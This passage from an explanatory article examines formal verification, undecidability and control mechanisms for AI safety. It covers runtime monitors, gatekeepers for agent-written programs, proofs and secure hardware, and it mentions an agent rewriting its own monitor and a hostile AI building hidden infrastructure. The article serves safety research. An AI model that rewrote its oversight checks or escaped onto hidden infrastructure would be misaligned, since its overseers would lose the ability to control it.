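where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the time, and α and β are positive constants. If the reward is never more than 100, α = 1 and β = 0.1 per minute, the penalty outweighs any reward after about 46 minutes. According to Melo and colleagues, this guarantees that the system eventually halts. But the penalty has an effect only if the system really follows this objective, and that is the inner alignment problem again. An external counter works whatever the system is trying to do, provided the system cannot change it.

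Melo and colleagues also say that once halting is guaranteed, alignment and other properties become decidable. This is true only if the length of the input is limited. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program p for n steps, and print a forbidden word if p has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it prints the word for some input if and only if p halts, so no algorithm can decide whether such programs ever print the word. The neural network in their example avoids this problem because its input has a fixed length.

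They acknowledge that a decidable question may have an unwelcome answer. The same method can produce a provably misaligned system. They also say the main practical difficulty with the filter is defining the judge.

### Larger computers and systems that change themselves

Even if every computer is finite, the question can become undecidable again if we want a guarantee that holds on computers of every size. In the last example, we can check what happens for any particular n, but no algorithm can decide for every p whether the forbidden word ever appears. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved a general result of this kind in 1950, showing that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures.

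This result also concerns a whole class of statements, so a particular statement may still have a proof that covers all sizes, as the proof for the adding machine does. An engineer who knows which computer a system will use may not need such a general guarantee.

Similarly, no algorithm can decide, for every program that rewrites itself, whether the next version will still be safe. Some systems can keep changing and still have a lasting guarantee, such as the system with two controllers in the previous section. Its advanced controller could rewrite itself at any moment, and x would still stay between −2 and 2, because the proof relies only on the limits on u, the monitor and the baseline controller. However, the advanced controller must not be able to rewrite the monitor or the baseline controller, which may be hard to ensure for an agent with wide access to its own computer.

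Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, and a fixed program can do it step by step. Coq, for example, checked the proof about five-state machines without having to discover any of it. This weakens another argument, that only an equally capable AI could supervise a very capable one, which would require an endless chain of supervisors. The argument may still hold for a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the other system will do.

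### Agents that write and run programs

An agent that writes programs and runs them comes closer to the general case in the theorems. In the preprint Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, the author studies a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether it may run. He considers three rules:

- The program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
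- What the program publishes does not depend on a secret.
- The program eventually answers every request.

The gatekeeper must base each decision on finite evidence that a machine can check. The first rule is like the halting problem, since the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program but cannot confirm every case of compliance. Under the other two rules, no method can confirm every case of compliance or every violation. To test for secrecy, for example, the gatekeeper could run a program with two different secrets and compare what the two runs publish. If one run has published less than the other so far, that run may have stopped or may only be slower.

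All three rules become decidable if they apply only to the first T steps, because the gatekeeper can run the program for that long. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs, so a checker that is always much faster must sometimes give a wrong answer or none. His simulations suggest that random programs rarely cause this difficulty, but agents do not write programs at random.

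However, a gatekeeper only has to admit the required programs and refuse the forbidden ones. It can either admit or refuse the rest, so it does not have to classify every program. For example, if agents only need to return stored numbers, the gatekeeper can admit only programs that load a number and return it.

Simple tests of this kind can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a certain type with three, four and five states. A test that rejected any model containing the forbidden operation never accepted an unsafe one. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

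He also compares several mechanisms that are already in use:

| Mechanism | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | Admits only operating-system extensions that it can prove safe | Some safe extensions |
| Ethereum's gas limit | Limits the computation in each transaction | Longer computations |
| Runtime monitor | Blocks a forbidden operation when a program attempts it | A verdict before the program runs |
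| Proof-carrying code | Admits programs that come with a valid proof | Safe programs without a proof |
| Review by a trusted AI model | Audits or rewrites code from an untrusted model | A guarantee for every program |

Rule writers can also make rules easier to check. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring a visible action, such as calling an audit program before writing any data. A finite record of a program's behaviour can confirm that it took this action, but not that it will never do something else.

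### What a proof of safety would have to cover

Pérez-Acle's first rule names a specific operation, unlike "do no harm". A critic in the discussion of the online essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* explains why this matters. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. That proof would have to describe every system the program might affect and every way it might damage them. For a piece of synthetic DNA, the proof would also have to cover human biology.

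To prove that a program is harmless, we need a definition of harm and a model of what the program's actions will do. This difficulty is separate from undecidability because it arises even for a program that only sends one fixed message and stops.

Steve Omohundro defends formal methods in the same discussion. He and Max Tegmark argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. He says the halting problem is not an obstacle because "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". He also argues that the laws of physics relevant to everyday life are completely known, and that engineers and scientists are starting to write their models in Lean, a program for checking proofs.

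Critics reply that knowing the basic laws is not enough. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and often rely on measurements instead of deriving large-scale behaviour from fundamental physics. One critic says even an expert could not predict from quantum field theory alone how water freezes under pressure. Another participant answers that a computer with unlimited power could calculate the freezing point from known physics, but even if this is true, it does not give engineers a model they can use in a proof.

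One participant asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. He replied that he was concentrating on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. This includes proving that software has no security holes and that hardware does not leak cryptographic keys. An untrusted AI could design a system and supply a proof that the design meets a requirement. A trusted checker would accept the design only if the proof was valid. Secure hardware could also limit how much computing power an AI can use and control whether it can copy itself.

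This plan does not require anyone to predict what the AI will do, and its requirements are much easier to state than "do no harm". But the participant who asked about the brain objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and a proof about the infrastructure cannot ensure that every AI runs on it.

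Omohundro also expects AI to make verified software quick and cheap to produce. Proofs would then take less time and money, but people would still have to decide what to prove and whether the model is accurate.

### Trained models without proofs

The large neural networks in today's AI systems are hard to verify because training improves their performance, usually without making them easy to reason about. The networks in the verification competition described in the previous section were small, and each requirement was a precise condition on a few physical quantities. A language model is far larger, and nobody has an equally precise definition of an acceptable answer to every question.

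Melo and colleagues describe several methods that developers use instead of proof. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Those predictions then guide further training. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers according to written principles and learns from the criticism. Evidence that these methods work comes from testing, and a model that does well in tests may still fail on inputs unlike those it was trained and tested on.

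Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block harmful outputs, come closest to the filter that Melo and colleagues propose, but they learn from examples what to block. If the classifier always runs, one can prove that every answer has passed it, but not that every answer is harmless.

Melo and colleagues want researchers to design new kinds of network with built-in guarantees instead of trying to explain networks after training. Their article contains no experiments, so it does not show whether such networks could match the abilities of existing ones.
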